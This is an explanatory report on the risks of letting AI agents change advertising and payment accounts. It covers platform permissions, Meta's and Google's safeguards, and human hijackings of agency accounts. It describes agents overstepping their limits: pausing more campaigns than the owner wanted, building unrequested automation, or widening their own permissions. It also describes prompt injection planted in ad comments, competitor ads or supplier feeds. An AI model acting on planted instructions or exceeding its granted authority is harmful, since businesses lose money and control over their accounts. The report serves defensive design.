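# Threat models for AI agents with write access to business accounts

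## What write access to a business account lets an AI agent do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools. A business can connect one to the accounts it uses to buy advertising, record sales or make payments. Some connections only let the agent read data, while others give it write access, which is permission to make changes such as raising a budget, stopping a campaign or deleting a record. A threat model describes what could be lost and how a person or program could cause the loss. Advertising accounts are a good main example because they spend money around the clock and nobody approves each payment.

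Suppose the owner of a furniture shop types "reduce wasted spend". A chatbot working from an exported spreadsheet might answer that one campaign spent 3,000 dollars last week, produced almost no sales and should be stopped. This is bad advice because people take a week or two to choose a sofa, so most of the sales from last week's clicks haven't happened yet. Advertisers call this delay conversion lag. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists it, along with confident mistakes and noisy alerts, as a difficulty in building an agent that people can trust with paid media. An owner who knows her customers will disagree with the chatbot's answer and lose only the minute she spent reading it.

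An agent with write access can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same figures and stop the campaign before the owner reads its summary. In Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* (PPC is pay-per-click advertising), Frederick Vallaeys gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant to pause two overspending groups of ads and draft a note to the client, without ever opening Google Ads. Vallaeys says a growing number of practitioners work this way every day. He co-founded Optmyzr, an advertising software company that sells a connector of this kind, so his sense of how common the practice is deserves some caution.

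*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and make payments, grades these systems by autonomy. At level 0, the agent advises and people act. At level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2, it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review. At level 3, people set only the goals and constraints. The shop owner's chatbot is at level 0. An agent that pauses campaigns on a one-line request and reports afterwards is closer to level 2, where, according to the survey, qualitatively new risks begin.

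### One budget change, from prompt to platform

Most of the new connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to AI agents through this protocol. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MCP*, links the protocol's spread to the number of integrations it saves. Connecting a dozen AI applications to a dozen data sources takes 144 integrations if each pair is joined separately, but 24 with a shared protocol.

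According to the social network X's documentation for its advertising server, an account owner signs in to X from the AI application and agrees to the access it requests. X then uses the OAuth sign-in standard to issue an access token, a digital key that lets software act in the account on the owner's behalf. The token's scope is the set of actions and accounts it covers. The `ads.read` permission covers reports, and `ads.write` covers changes. A third permission, `offline.access`, lets the application renew the token, which otherwise expires after about two hours.

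The application next retrieves the server's list of 23 tools, each with a description of the values it requires. If asked to reduce waste, the model might first make tool calls, which are structured requests to a program, to `list_campaigns` and `get_account_stats`, and receive the results as text. It would then most likely call `update_campaign` with the campaign's identifier and a new daily budget. The application sends this request to X with the token. X's server changes the budget if the token is valid, the `ads.write` scope has been granted, and the user has access to the account.

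Those checks establish whose key the software holds and what the key permits. X's documentation doesn't describe any check for whether the owner asked for a particular change, or whether a $5,000 budget should have been $500. Writing a limit into the prompt doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Vallaeys, in Search Engine Journal, calls an instruction such as "Don't spend more than $500" a "suggestion, not a control", and recommends enforcing limits in the connector, where the change would take place.

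X has one built-in safeguard, which starts every new campaign paused so that it spends nothing until activation. *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (Rijo, 2026) describes activation as something a person does. But X lists `activate_campaign` among the agent's tools, so an agent can create a campaign in one call and start it in the next. The safeguard also doesn't cover campaigns that are already running, which are the ones whose budgets people usually want to change.

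Scopes can be far coarser than X's. Google has a single scope for its whole Ads API, the interface through which other software works with Google Ads. Google's setup guide, *MCP server*, describes the server as read-only but has users grant that scope. The read-only limit therefore comes from the server's short list of tools, and anyone who took the token could bypass it by calling the API directly.

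### The parts of an ad account

An ad account is a hierarchy. Campaigns are at the top, each with an objective such as sales or website visits. A campaign contains ad sets, which specify who sees the ads and often how much to bid, and each ad set contains ads. Google calls ad sets "ad groups", and X calls them "line items". Budgets attach to a campaign or an ad set, depending on the platform. The hierarchy matters for safety because an action at one level affects everything below it. For example, pausing a campaign stops every ad in it.

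An advertising account also has billing, user roles and customer lists. The platform charges a card or line of credit as the ads run. User roles range from analysts, who can only view the account, to administrators, who can add and remove other users. Customer lists contain email addresses or phone numbers that a business uploads so that the platform can advertise to those people or to others like them. Platforms generally scramble these lists on upload and do not return them in readable form, so an agent could delete or misuse a list more easily than copy it. Contact details that people submit through sales forms are more exposed because someone at the business has to be able to read them.

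Advertising agencies usually work through a manager account, which gives one login access to many clients' accounts. Microsoft Advertising's *AI Max for Search and other product news for August 2026* (2026) mentions an agency whose audit dashboard covers more than 120 accounts. An AI agent's token normally has the same access as the person who signed in, so an agent that needs only one client's account may get access to all of them.

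### Which platforms accept changes from outside agents

By November 2026, seven large ad platforms had official MCP servers and Pinterest had announced one, according to Bhavin M. (2026), in *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms*. The changes these servers can make vary widely. Levitan and Patel (2026), in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, say Meta's server can create, edit and delete at every level of the ad hierarchy. Despins (2026), in *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*, announces similar powers over campaigns, and TikTok offers the longest list of tools. Google's server gained four write tools in November but still can't change budgets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*. Snapchat's server is read-only, according to Snap's guide, *Ads MCP*.

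| Platform | What an outside agent can change through the official server | Stage and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Campaigns, ad sets, ads, customer lists, product catalogs | Open to any developer with a Meta app since 16 July 2026; page updated 22 September 2026 | Levitan and Patel |
| TikTok | Campaigns, budgets, bids, audiences, creative material | Launched 13 May 2026; TikTok's page is undated | TikTok; Rijo |
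| Amazon | Campaigns and account-level settings | Open beta for partners, 2 February 2026 | Despins |
| X | Campaigns, line items, targeting, ads | August 2026 | X; Rijo |
| Google | Assets such as images and links, videos, labels; not campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords | 2 November 2026 | Rijo |
| Microsoft | Nothing | Read-only on 31 August 2026 | Microsoft Advertising |
| Snapchat | Nothing; write access planned | Undated page | Snap |

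The table covers only official servers. Optmyzr and other companies sell connectors that can write to Google Ads, so an advertiser cannot conclude from Google's row that no agent can change its Google budgets. Rijo credits Meta with being the first large platform to let outside agents build and change campaigns, from April 2026, but Amazon's February announcement had already included both abilities.

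### Harms and routes

The most obvious harm is unauthorised spending. An agent can add an extra zero to a budget or launch a campaign by mistake, and the platform charges the card as usual. It can also stop a campaign, and the lost sales are harder to notice than an unexpected charge. An agent that writes ads can publish damaging or unlawful ones, such as ads with a wrong price, a forbidden health claim or a photograph that the business has no right to use.

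An agent can also transfer data out of the account without authorisation. This is called data exfiltration, and it requires only read access. The Amazon server, for example, gives agents access to billing and financial data. Agents often hold several connections at once, and according to Vallaeys, third-party connectors can bring in profit margins and client emails, so a leak could expose more than advertising figures. Snap makes the advertiser responsible for any agent's compliance with its data retention and deletion rules.

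The last harm is losing the account. An intruder who becomes an administrator, or who links the account to their own manager account, can lock the owner out and spend money on the owner's card. In August 2026, Microsoft Advertising introduced a rule requiring two identifiers instead of one in new linking requests, to prevent fraudulent linking. None of X's 23 tools adds a user, so an owner is more likely to lose an X account through a stolen login than through an agent using its normal tools. Ads that break a platform's rules can also get an account suspended.

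An agent can cause these harms by mistake, without an attacker. The furniture shop's agent misread a time lag. Search Engine Journal gives the example of an agent that confuses campaigns with ad groups and builds dozens of new campaigns when the user wanted a few ad groups. An agent can also overreach, which means it understands the goal but pursues it further than its user would allow. If told to cut waste, it might pause every campaign with below-average returns, including the one that introduces new customers to the shop. Vallaeys reports a mild real example from his own product, which tried to build new automation rules just to fetch some simple data. Nothing broke, but it wasted time and added to computing costs.

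In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. An advertising agent reads a lot of untrusted input, meaning anything an outsider could have written, such as comments under ads, form entries and competitors' web pages. Snap warns its customers that an agent may act on hidden instructions and do anything its granted scope allows. Snapchat's agents do not have write access yet, so the warning currently concerns data.

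A thief who has an access token can act on the account without going through the model. Short-lived tokens limit the damage, but X also issues refresh tokens that can be used to get new ones, and a thief who has both keeps access until somebody revokes it. On Snapchat, revoking access takes effect within a few minutes and disconnects every agent the user has connected, which is inconvenient in daily use but useful in an emergency.

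The remaining route is a dishonest counterparty, such as a website selling worthless traffic or a supplier sending an inflated invoice. This attack needs no hidden instruction, only for the agent to accept a false claim about something it was supposed to judge. Mao and colleagues treat trust between agents as one of five dimensions of threat, and they note that a proposed remedy, a third agent that checks the goods before payment, becomes a target too. Their survey deals mainly with agents that pay other agents directly. In an ordinary ad account the seller is the platform, so this route matters mainly when the agent also buys from publishers or pays bills.

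### The confused deputy and excessive agency

Prompt injection is a new form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write in the directory where the system kept its billing records. A user without access to those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. In an ad account, the outsider might be a stranger who can't change the shop's budget but can comment on its ads. If the agent that summarises comments also holds `ads.write`, an instruction planted in a comment may be enough to move money, because the platform receives a valid token from the right user with the right scope.

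The standard precaution is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. On X, this means not giving `ads.write` to an agent that only reports. Vallaeys suggests a separate login that reaches fewer accounts. Adform, an advertising technology company, published 29 functions for agents in July 2026, all of them read-only. Rijo says the company repeatedly described this as a design choice. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, though it does not make the deputy harder to confuse.

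The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, classes agents that violate this rule under "excessive agency", which it traces to excess functions, permissions or autonomy. Excess functions are tools that the task does not require. TikTok advertises around 400 tools, and connected agents gain new ones automatically, so an agent that its owner approved in May could do more by December without anyone approving the additions. TikTok's lighter mode loads about 40 tools at first, but the agent can still find others on demand, so the mode reduces the text loaded without limiting what the agent can do.

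An agent's permissions depend on the credentials it uses, so an agent that reports on one client while signed in as an agency manager with access to 120 has excess permissions, even if it has few tools. Autonomy becomes excessive when an agent can take consequential actions without anyone confirming them. Platforms sometimes promote this as a benefit. In Digiday's *TikTok launches MCP server to let AI agents run campaigns*, a TikTok executive says that agents will be able to plan, launch and optimise campaigns "without manual intervention". That may be sensible for moving ten dollars between two ads, but it probably is not for launching a campaign in a new country.

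### What makes an action dangerous

Those two cases differ in amount, speed, reversibility and visibility. For spending, the loss is roughly the extra spending per day, multiplied by the days until somebody notices and stops it, minus whatever the business can recover. If an agent raises a budget from 500 to 5,000 dollars a day at six on Friday evening, the platform spends all of it, and the owner notices and stops it at nine on Monday morning, the extra cost is 4,500 dollars times 2.625 days, or about 11,800 dollars. A spending cap of 1,000 dollars a day, enforced by the platform or payment provider, would hold the extra cost to about 1,300 dollars.

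An agent can work fast enough to repeat an error before anyone sees the first instance. One software company told Levitan and Patel that its agent found every ad in a 270-ad account in 2.4 seconds. The agent was only reading, and edits may well take longer, but a person working through the same ads by hand would have had time to reconsider.

Whether an action can be undone depends on its effects. One call can restart a paused campaign, but it does not bring back customers who bought elsewhere in the meantime. The business has already paid for any clicks on its ads, and it cannot recall data that has left its systems. Mao and colleagues complain that research on language-model security often treats finance as just another use and overlooks the fact that transactions are irreversible.

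People easily overlook how hard some failures and changes are to see. An overspend appears on a bill, but a script can fail unnoticed. Vallaeys recalls in Search Engine Journal that one of his scripts, which tracked the quality scores of a client's ads, exceeded a time limit on a large account and stopped without an error message. The weekly report stopped arriving, but nobody noticed until the client asked for it, and by then the figures could not be recovered. An agent's changes are also hard to identify and explain, because the Google Ads change log records them as made through the API under the user's own email address and gives no reason for them.

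## Meta's ads server for outside agents

Meta opened its ad accounts to outside agents about two months after some advertisers lost their accounts for connecting an agent. *AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More*, a weekly column by Jon Loomer, who trains Meta advertisers, relays reports from early 2026 that Meta shut down accounts without warning after their owners linked them to AI agents. One advertiser reported losing 17 accounts. Loomer guessed that Meta hadn't intended the shutdowns and that its systems weren't prepared for so many automated requests.

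On 29 April 2026, Meta launched its own connectors in an open beta. PPC Land's *meta opens its ad system to claude and chatgpt* (2026) calls this the first time Meta had given outside AI systems this level of access. The connectors all used Meta's ads MCP server and at first worked with Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity. On 16 July, Meta opened the server to any developer with a Meta app, a registration that identifies a piece of software to Meta. This let companies connect agents inside their own products. Levitan and Patel updated their announcement of this change on 22 September, and it now describes a way to set rules for agents across many ad accounts at once.

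### What an agent can create, edit and delete

Meta's *Ad creation and management*, from July 2026, lists tools for managing campaigns and audiences. As on X, new campaigns, ad sets and ads start paused, but the agent has a tool for activating them. Campaigns that are already running lack this safeguard, and Nico (2026), in *How to Set Up the Meta Ads MCP in 3 Steps*, warns that edits to them go live immediately. According to Meta's developer page *Best Practices*, last updated in 2024, changing an ad's picture, wording or targeting sends it back for review, but changing its budget, bid or schedule doesn't. An agent could therefore increase a budget tenfold without triggering a review.

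"Custom audience" is Meta's name for a customer list or a similar group, such as recent visitors to the advertiser's website. A catalog holds the products, prices and pictures that Meta uses to assemble ads automatically. Its contents often come from a product feed, a file or web address that the business keeps up to date. The table shows the call in each group of calls that could do the most damage by itself.

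| Group | What an agent can do | Worst single call | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns, ad sets and ads | Create (paused), edit, activate; turn Instagram posts into ads | `ads_update_entity`, raising the budget of a running campaign | Higher spending starts with no second step and no ad review |
| Custom audiences | Create, edit, add or remove people, delete | `ads_delete_custom_audience` | The business must rebuild the audience from its own records, if it kept them |
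| Catalogs | Create and rename catalogs; edit products and prices; delete products, product sets and feeds | `ads_catalog_product_feed_delete` | Every product that came only from that feed disappears from the catalog |

A model could easily confuse the catalog tool that deletes a product set with the one that deletes a feed. According to Meta's *Catalog creation and management*, deleting a product set removes only a grouping of products, whereas deleting a feed also removes the products it supplied. If the furniture shop has a single feed, one mistaken call could empty its catalog and leave its catalog ads with nothing to show. The shop could register the feed again, but it would lose sales until Meta had read the file.

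Levitan and Patel also say that agents can delete campaigns, but Meta's tool list, which is two days older than their announcement, has no tool for this. Meta's *Ads CLI*, the guide to a command-line program that Meta released alongside the connectors, describes how to delete campaigns and whole catalogs. Users can turn off the program's confirmation prompts so that scripts can run unattended. An agent that can run commands on a computer might use this program as well as the MCP server, so an owner who restricts only the server may leave the account accessible through the program.

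### Sign-in, roles and app review

Meta controls sign-in, and its *Get started* gives developers two methods. The user can log in through Facebook and approve the access, or the developer can supply an access token directly. Sign-in keeps out strangers but does not stop a thief who has a stolen token. According to Nico, the user can limit the connection to one business at the login screen. Snap also requires an administrator at each business customer to approve an agent before anyone else there can connect it, which protects the business from its own staff's choices.

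Meta also limits the agent to the user's own role. According to a copy of Meta's help text published by ChatArchitect, the roles range from viewing ads and reports, through editing ads, to full control of finances and permissions. Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* warns that the connector inherits its user's access. If an agent signs in as a view-only user, then, a mistake, a planted instruction or a stolen token should not lead to a budget change. But the people most likely to connect an agent edit campaigns for a living, so their roles already let the agent make changes.

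Permissions apply to the app. For a developer-supplied token, Meta lists seven permissions to grant, including `ads_read` for reports and `ads_management` for changes. Agencies and other companies that handle clients' data must also submit their app for review and request a higher level of access. The review lets Meta reject a careless or dishonest app before it reaches hundreds of clients, but it doesn't examine the individual changes that an approved app makes later. Sharing an app is also risky. Bello's *Meta Ads MCP ban* says several outside companies sent all their customers' requests through one shared app, and when Meta flagged the app, every account behind it was affected.

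### Whether the rules can limit amounts

Meta's rules specify what an agent can do in a particular ad account or catalog. Levitan and Patel give the example of an agent that can read performance data but can't change budgets, campaigns or ads. Because Meta enforces the rule on its server, it holds even if the model has misunderstood its task or followed an instruction hidden in a comment. It probably doesn't hold against someone who steals the token and calls Meta's Marketing API directly, since Meta presents these as rules for the MCP server. They may not apply to the Ads CLI either, since it uses the same API.

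At first, owners could set rules only one account or catalog at a time, in Meta's business settings. An agency with 120 clients can now use its own software to apply the same rule to all of them, and to each new client as soon as it connects. This removes the period when an agent has access but nobody has restricted it. But software can also loosen the rules. An agent that can write and run its own code, and has a token that can change the rules, might widen its own permissions. It is safest to keep the credentials for changing rules where the agent can't reach them.

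Levitan and Patel's examples all concern kinds of action, and they leave the list of supported rule types to a separate best-practices guide. The evidence for limits on amounts is second-hand. *Permissions Are The New Media Plan*, by Magnet, a consultancy that sells help with such settings, describes a switch for each ability, such as editing budgets or targeting, and budget caps that block anything over a set ceiling. Magnet attributes this to another publication, Foreground, and doesn't say whether the ceiling applies to each budget or to the whole account. If it applies to each budget, a daily ceiling of 1,000 dollars would still let an agent commit the business to 20,000 dollars a day by raising 20 campaigns to the maximum.

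An advertiser who needs a firm limit can use the account spending limit, a total that Meta enforces across all campaigns. None of the campaign and audience tools Meta lists changes it. If the account has 2,000 dollars left under its limit on Friday evening, a mistaken budget can't cost more than that by Monday. But profitable campaigns also stop when the account reaches the limit.

Meta also limits how often some numbers can change, but these limits give little protection against a large error. According to Meta's *Marketing API Rate Limiting*, an advertiser can change the account spending limit ten times a day, and a separate limit applies to budget changes for each ad set, which Bello puts at four an hour. An increase from $100 to $10,000 counts as one change. Small increases also add up. The marketing agency Elevarus recommends in *The Meta Ads MCP for Claude* that no single increase exceed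 20 percent and that a person approve each one. Without the approvals, four 20 percent increases in an hour would more than double a budget (1.2⁴ is about 2.07).

Frequent changes may also put the account at risk. Bello quotes Meta's help centre as saying that a ban just for using the server is "unlikely", but he argues that rapid bursts of changes and repeated retries after an error can still trigger one. Meta mentions automation in its notices to banned advertisers but doesn't identify the offending requests, so his list of causes is partly guesswork. He also sells a connector that spaces out changes. Still, the reported bans were permanent and covered every account in the business's portfolio, a far larger loss than a budget mistake, so it makes sense to have an agent wait after an error.

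### Approval, the activity log and agents' names

An approval gate holds an action until a person confirms it. Levitan and Patel suggest starting an account in a read-only or "approval-required" state and widening the agent's permissions as trust grows. They don't explain whether Meta itself holds changes for approval. Meta's tool documentation leaves the confirmation before activation to the AI client, the application where the user talks to the agent. The newsletter Inside DTC Marketing Tech advises users to set every tool to "Needs Approval" when they connect. That can stop mistakes, overreach and planted instructions if the person reads the request. But a company that builds its own application might leave out the confirmation request, and since July any company with a Meta app can connect its own application.

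Meta has been stricter with its separate server for software developers. When that server launched in late June, only one of its ten tools could change anything (PPC Land, 2026). *Meta's developer MCP gains six tools that let AI agents create apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October Meta added four tools that write to developer accounts after a confirmation, and capped app creation at 15 calls a day. A similar daily cap on activating campaigns would limit how often an agent could repeat an error in an ad account.

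The activity log, which Meta keeps, records changes after they happen. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* describes a group of tools that give agents the same history as the campaign history page in Ads Manager, Meta's interface for advertisers. The log doesn't block any route to harm, but it can limit the loss from an error by helping somebody notice it sooner. The owner should read the history in Ads Manager or have a separate program check it, because an agent that misread a campaign's results may also give a misleading summary of what it changed.

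Finally, Meta asks each agent to send its name and version with every request, and preferably the name of its model. Meta makes this request in *llms.txt*, a file of guidance for AI systems that read its developer site, where it also tells agents not to impersonate one another. The agent's own software supplies this information, and Meta describes no check that it is true, so a thief can omit or forge it. The information could still help Meta trace a fault that affects many customers of the same product, if that product identifies itself accurately.

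### What early users complained about

The sharpest complaints date from May 2026, and most came from companies with something to sell. Nico, the founder of AdKit, which sells an advertising tool with a draft mode, wrote that the server had no undo, draft mode or confirmation screen. Elevarus, an agency whose article ends by offering a consultation, complained that the access token covered the whole account, so an agent could still make changes in a conversation that the user thought of as read-only.

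Meta's documents support much of Nico's complaint, since they describe no draft stage for edits to existing campaigns and mention a confirmation only before activation. Meta's tool list also includes `ads_activate_entity`, which lets an agent activate campaigns. Nico is therefore too reassuring when he writes that users activate new campaigns manually in Ads Manager, and that this prevents an agent from accidentally launching an expensive one. Loomer makes the same claim but adds that the agent can activate campaigns on request. Starting a campaign paused gives the owner a chance to review it, but only if the client asks before activation.

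Elevarus is right that read and write access come together, because Meta instructs developers to grant both. Elevarus recommends a system user (an account for software) whose token has only the `ads_read` permission. This may not work, because Meta doesn't state that its ads server accepts such a token, and Nico says a missing permission can produce an error. If the connection fails, an owner can get much of the same protection by giving the system user a view-only role or setting a read-only rule on the account.

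Rules also let an owner forbid budget changes even when the token permits them, so Elevarus' claim that nothing on Meta's side would block an individual tool no longer holds. The rules don't add an undo function.

### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that writes

Meta's general guide to its MCP servers, dated June 2026, advises developers not to give write permissions to agents that process untrusted input. The guide lists only the developer server, where users can choose "Read" or "Manage" for each app. Meta's setup page for the ads server offers no such choice, so an advertiser has to follow the advice by other means. X makes the advice easier to follow with its separate `ads.write` scope.

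The advice is sound, but it would rule out many jobs that people want an advertising agent to do. An agent connected only to Meta's ads server can still read text written by outsiders, because one of the server's tools searches a public library of other companies' ads. A competitor could plant an instruction in one of those ads.

Suppose the furniture shop wants an agent to look after its ads every morning. The agent reads the comments under the ads, opens the landing pages (the pages people reach by clicking the ads) and checks a sofa supplier's product feed. It then pauses ads for sofas that have sold out and moves their budget to other ads. Strangers write the comments, customers may have left reviews on the landing pages, and the supplier writes the product descriptions. If one agent does the whole job, any of these people could plant an instruction that turns the agent into a confused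 deputy.

The shop could instead use two agents, a reader and a writer. The reader sees the comments, pages and feed but can't change anything in the ad account. For each product, it fills in a short form with the product's number and one of four conditions: available, sold out, page broken or complaint received. An ordinary program without a language model rejects any form that contains anything else. The writer receives the completed forms and the sales figures but never sees the original text. An instruction to raise a budget can no longer reach the writer, because the form has no place for it.

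Levitan and Patel describe rules that apply to an ad account or a catalog, and they don't mention different rules for different agents. A read-only rule meant for the reader agent might also stop the writer agent. The shop can avoid this by giving the reader a separate login with a view-only role and using the rules to restrict the writer. For instance, the rules could let the writer pause ads and change budgets but not edit audiences or catalogs.

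Some risk remains because the reader can still be wrong. A stranger might get a sofa's ad paused by falsely commenting that the sofa has sold out, without hiding any instruction in the comment, and a supplier could do the same with a false entry in the feed. The shop can reduce this risk by having the program check the shop's stock records before the writer acts, and by limiting the number of pauses. If each ad brings in 200 dollars of sales a day and the program allows three pauses a day, false reports could cost the shop about 600 dollars before the owner's next morning check. Without a limit, they could pause every ad in the account.

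The separation also weakens if the shop adds a box for free-text notes to the form for convenience. The notes would help the writer understand a complaint, but the box would also let a planted instruction through. The writer also needs a short list of tools, because if it can search other companies' ads or read the supplier's product descriptions, it is processing untrusted input again.

The reader could still leak data, because an agent that can open web pages may be able to send information out by including it in the address it requests. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which limits the risky abilities that one agent may combine, covers this danger as well as write access. The furniture shop's reader does not need sales figures or customer lists, so the shop should block its access to both and allow it to open only the shop's own landing pages.

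## Google Ads: hijacked accounts, second-administrator approval and an agent server that cannot spend

In 2025 and 2026, criminals used stolen staff logins to take over the Google Ads accounts of many advertising agencies. The intruders were people, but they had the same write access that an AI agent gets when an employee signs it in. Their actions suggest what someone might attempt with a stolen access token or a planted instruction.

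### What the intruders did

Reva Minkoff, who runs the agency Digital4Startups, describes one takeover in Search Engine Land's *Google Ads MCC hacked?* (an MCC is a Google manager account). At midnight on 5 January 2026, intruders got in through a junior employee's login, after failing with two of her colleagues' logins the same night. The agency's two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, didn't stop them because they had controlled the login for months and had registered their own second factor.

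The hijackers removed everyone else from the manager account, changed its allowed email domain for new users to Gmail, and let in more than a dozen people. They then set up another manager account in the agency's name and invited most of the clients to link to it, though none accepted. Inside the client accounts, they removed users, changed payment methods and launched a few campaigns. They also attempted half-million-dollar card charges on two accounts where they ran no ads.

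The intruders spent only about $100. The card companies refused the large charges, and the intruders lost access within eight hours. The agency needed just over a week to get back in and about two weeks to recover fully. Some clients had kept administrator access to their own accounts, so they could disconnect those accounts from the hijacked manager account and let the agency reset their billing before it regained its own access.

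Three agencies that lost accounts between August and October 2025 fared much worse. In AdExchanger's *Google Ad Buyers Are (Still) Being Duped By Sophisticated Account Takeover Scams*, two of them put their losses in the millions of dollars. The third lost less than a million because its daily budgets were in the tens of thousands. All three still couldn't use some client accounts after the fraudsters had gone. Google told AdExchanger that it restores access and issues credits "as necessary". The agencies spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals from Google, so outsiders can't check their figures. They didn't know where most of the money went, although one buyer suspected that some of it was spent on ads on websites the fraudsters owned.

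In *HACKED*, an episode of her Google Ads podcast, Jyll Saskin Gales relays a report from the agency SmartSites that intruders removed its staff and clients from thousands of accounts in three minutes. Search Engine World's *Google Ads Introduces Multi-Party Approval To Address Mass Adwords Hacking* mentions a firm that lost access to more than 1,000 client accounts, and quotes an unnamed agency that needed six months to begin recovering. An alert would usually arrive too late to stop a three-minute takeover, so a useful check has to come before the change.

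Gales and Minkoff disagree about the safest way to pay. Minkoff's invoiced clients were never charged because the agency caught the false items before billing. Gales warns that an agency on monthly invoicing can't stop the charges by cancelling a card and may have to fight Google for a refund. Both can be right, since an invoice gives the victim time to dispute a charge but doesn't stop the spending. Minkoff has heard of companies that lost hundreds of thousands of dollars through connected bank accounts, and advises against connecting one.

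In Minkoff's case, the intruders began by taking control of the account and launched few ads. An attacker could gain the same control by getting an agent signed in as an administrator to invite a stranger. Google doesn't let people with Standard access invite users, so that level suits an agent that edits campaigns, and Read only access suits one that writes reports. The junior employee in Minkoff's agency didn't need administrator access either.

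### Which changes need a second administrator

Google launched multi-party approval for changes to who controls an account in February 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Multi-Party Approval Aims To Stop Hijacking Ads Accounts* (2026). Google lists three actions that one administrator can request but another must approve before they take effect: adding a user, removing a user and changing a user's role. Requests expire after 20 days, and Google announces them only inside Google Ads, not by email.

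In September, JumpFly's *Google Ads Is Tightening Account Security* (2026) gave a longer list of actions that includes linking an account to a manager account and some billing changes. The longer list is plausible because JumpFly is an agency that handles these requests for clients, and Google had said it might add actions.

Budgets are not on either list. *Google Ads Multi-Party Approval Is Live July 27* (2026), by another agency, Common Thread Collective, says explicitly that changes to bids, budgets, ads and targeting need no second approval. Pausing a campaign is the same kind of routine edit. Google has a weaker check for some of these changes, called "Confirm it's you", which may ask the person at the keyboard for a code or a fingerprint.

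Google lists unusual budget changes, bulk changes and ads that lead to a new web domain among the possible triggers for its identity check. The check establishes only who is making the change, so an owner who accidentally typed an extra zero in a budget would pass it.

| Action | Second administrator | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a user, change a role | Required | Passkey, for some advertisers |
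| Link the account to a manager account | Required, according to JumpFly | Passkey, for some advertisers |
| Change billing details | Sometimes, according to JumpFly | Passkey, for some advertisers |
| Raise a campaign's budget | Not required | Possible if the change looks unusual |
| Pause a campaign | Not required | Possible if it is part of a bulk change |

Google has a practical reason to exempt budget changes from second-administrator approval. Agencies make them all day, and constant requests would lead to approval fatigue. But Google could require approval only for large changes, such as any increase to more than double the old budget. That would catch an extra zero in a budget without delaying ordinary adjustments.

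### Requests that come through the API

An April 2026 copy of Google's help page exempts "API users" from multi-party approval, so software acting for an administrator could apparently have added a user then without a second person's consent. Common Thread Collective repeated the exemption in late July, but it was probably out of date by then, because Google's *Ads Developer Blog* had announced multi-party approvals for the API on 25 June. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google also added them to three older versions of the API.

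Google's later guide for developers lists the same three actions and explains how software can approve a request using the credentials of an authorised user other than the requester. This check compares the two users' identities but doesn't establish whether a person has read the request. If an agency keeps two administrators' tokens on one server, an agent with access to both, or a thief who copied them, could make a request and then approve it. The approver's credentials should therefore stay off any machine that the agent can use.

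### Accounts with too few administrators

In May 2026, the only administrator of an advertiser's account tried to promote another user to administrator and found that Google required a second administrator's approval. PPC Land reports that the same problem came up in July, when Google began asking for a written justification before removing a user. A client of the agency JumpFly, whose second administrator had left the company, spent three weeks dealing with Google's support staff, who can't approve a request on a customer's behalf. JumpFly then discovered that it could have approved the request itself because it was linked to the account.

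Google has since said that approval applies to accounts with "3 or more active administrators", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Won't Let Free Email Accounts Take Sensitive Actions* (2026). Common Thread Collective puts the threshold at more than three and says Google suspends the rule when only one administrator remains. Google's own wording is more reliable. A threshold spares small businesses the deadlock but leaves them without the protection. If the furniture shop's owner is its only administrator, an attacker can take the account with one stolen login.

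She could appoint two more administrators, which would make the shop less likely to lose the account but somewhat more exposed to unauthorised spending. Suppose each login has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. With one administrator, the chance of a takeover is 2 percent. With three, an intruder needs two logins to add or remove users, and the chance falls to about 0.12 percent. But any one of the three logins is enough to raise a budget, and the chance that at least one is stolen is about 5.9 percent. The real figures would be less favourable, because the same fraudulent email often goes to everyone in a company.

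### Passkeys, delays and old tokens

A passkey is a sign-in credential that a person unlocks on their own device, for example with a fingerprint. It works only on the genuine website, which defeats the trick Gales describes, in which a fake login page passes the victim's password and second factor to the real one. PPC Land dates Google's passkey requirement for sensitive actions, such as changing users or account links, to 15 July 2026. Google's *Use a passkey to complete sensitive actions* also lists billing changes.

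New passkeys don't work immediately. Google's help page gives the wait as one to two days in one place, 48 hours in another and seven days in a third, so a business should allow a week. The delay makes it harder for an intruder to create a passkey and lock out the owner on the same night. It would have helped less against the attackers of Minkoff's agency, who had had access for more than two months.

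Google's passkey rule affects agents mainly when someone first connects them. According to PPC Land's *Google bans programmatic proxies from Ads API access*, since 5 August a user has needed a passkey to create a new refresh token. Google's *Security requirements* says existing refresh tokens still work. An agent that the shop connected in June can therefore keep using its token without a passkey, and so can anyone who stole that token. Search Engine Land adds that the rule doesn't affect service accounts, which are logins for software.

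PinMeTo's *Google Ads API pilots secure access for manager accounts* describes an optional Google pilot, announced on 3 August, in which the owner of a manager account lists the applications that may make the most sensitive API requests. This would block a thief who tried to use an unlisted application, but it wouldn't stop a listed application from making a mistake.

### Limits on spending

Google sometimes applies a daily spending limit to a whole account, which overrides the campaign budgets. When the account reaches the limit, its ads stop until the next day. Google says it does this mainly when the advertiser hasn't completed identity verification or something about the account looks suspicious. Google chooses the amount and removes the limit once its concerns are resolved, so an established advertiser can't count on having one when an agent makes a mistake.

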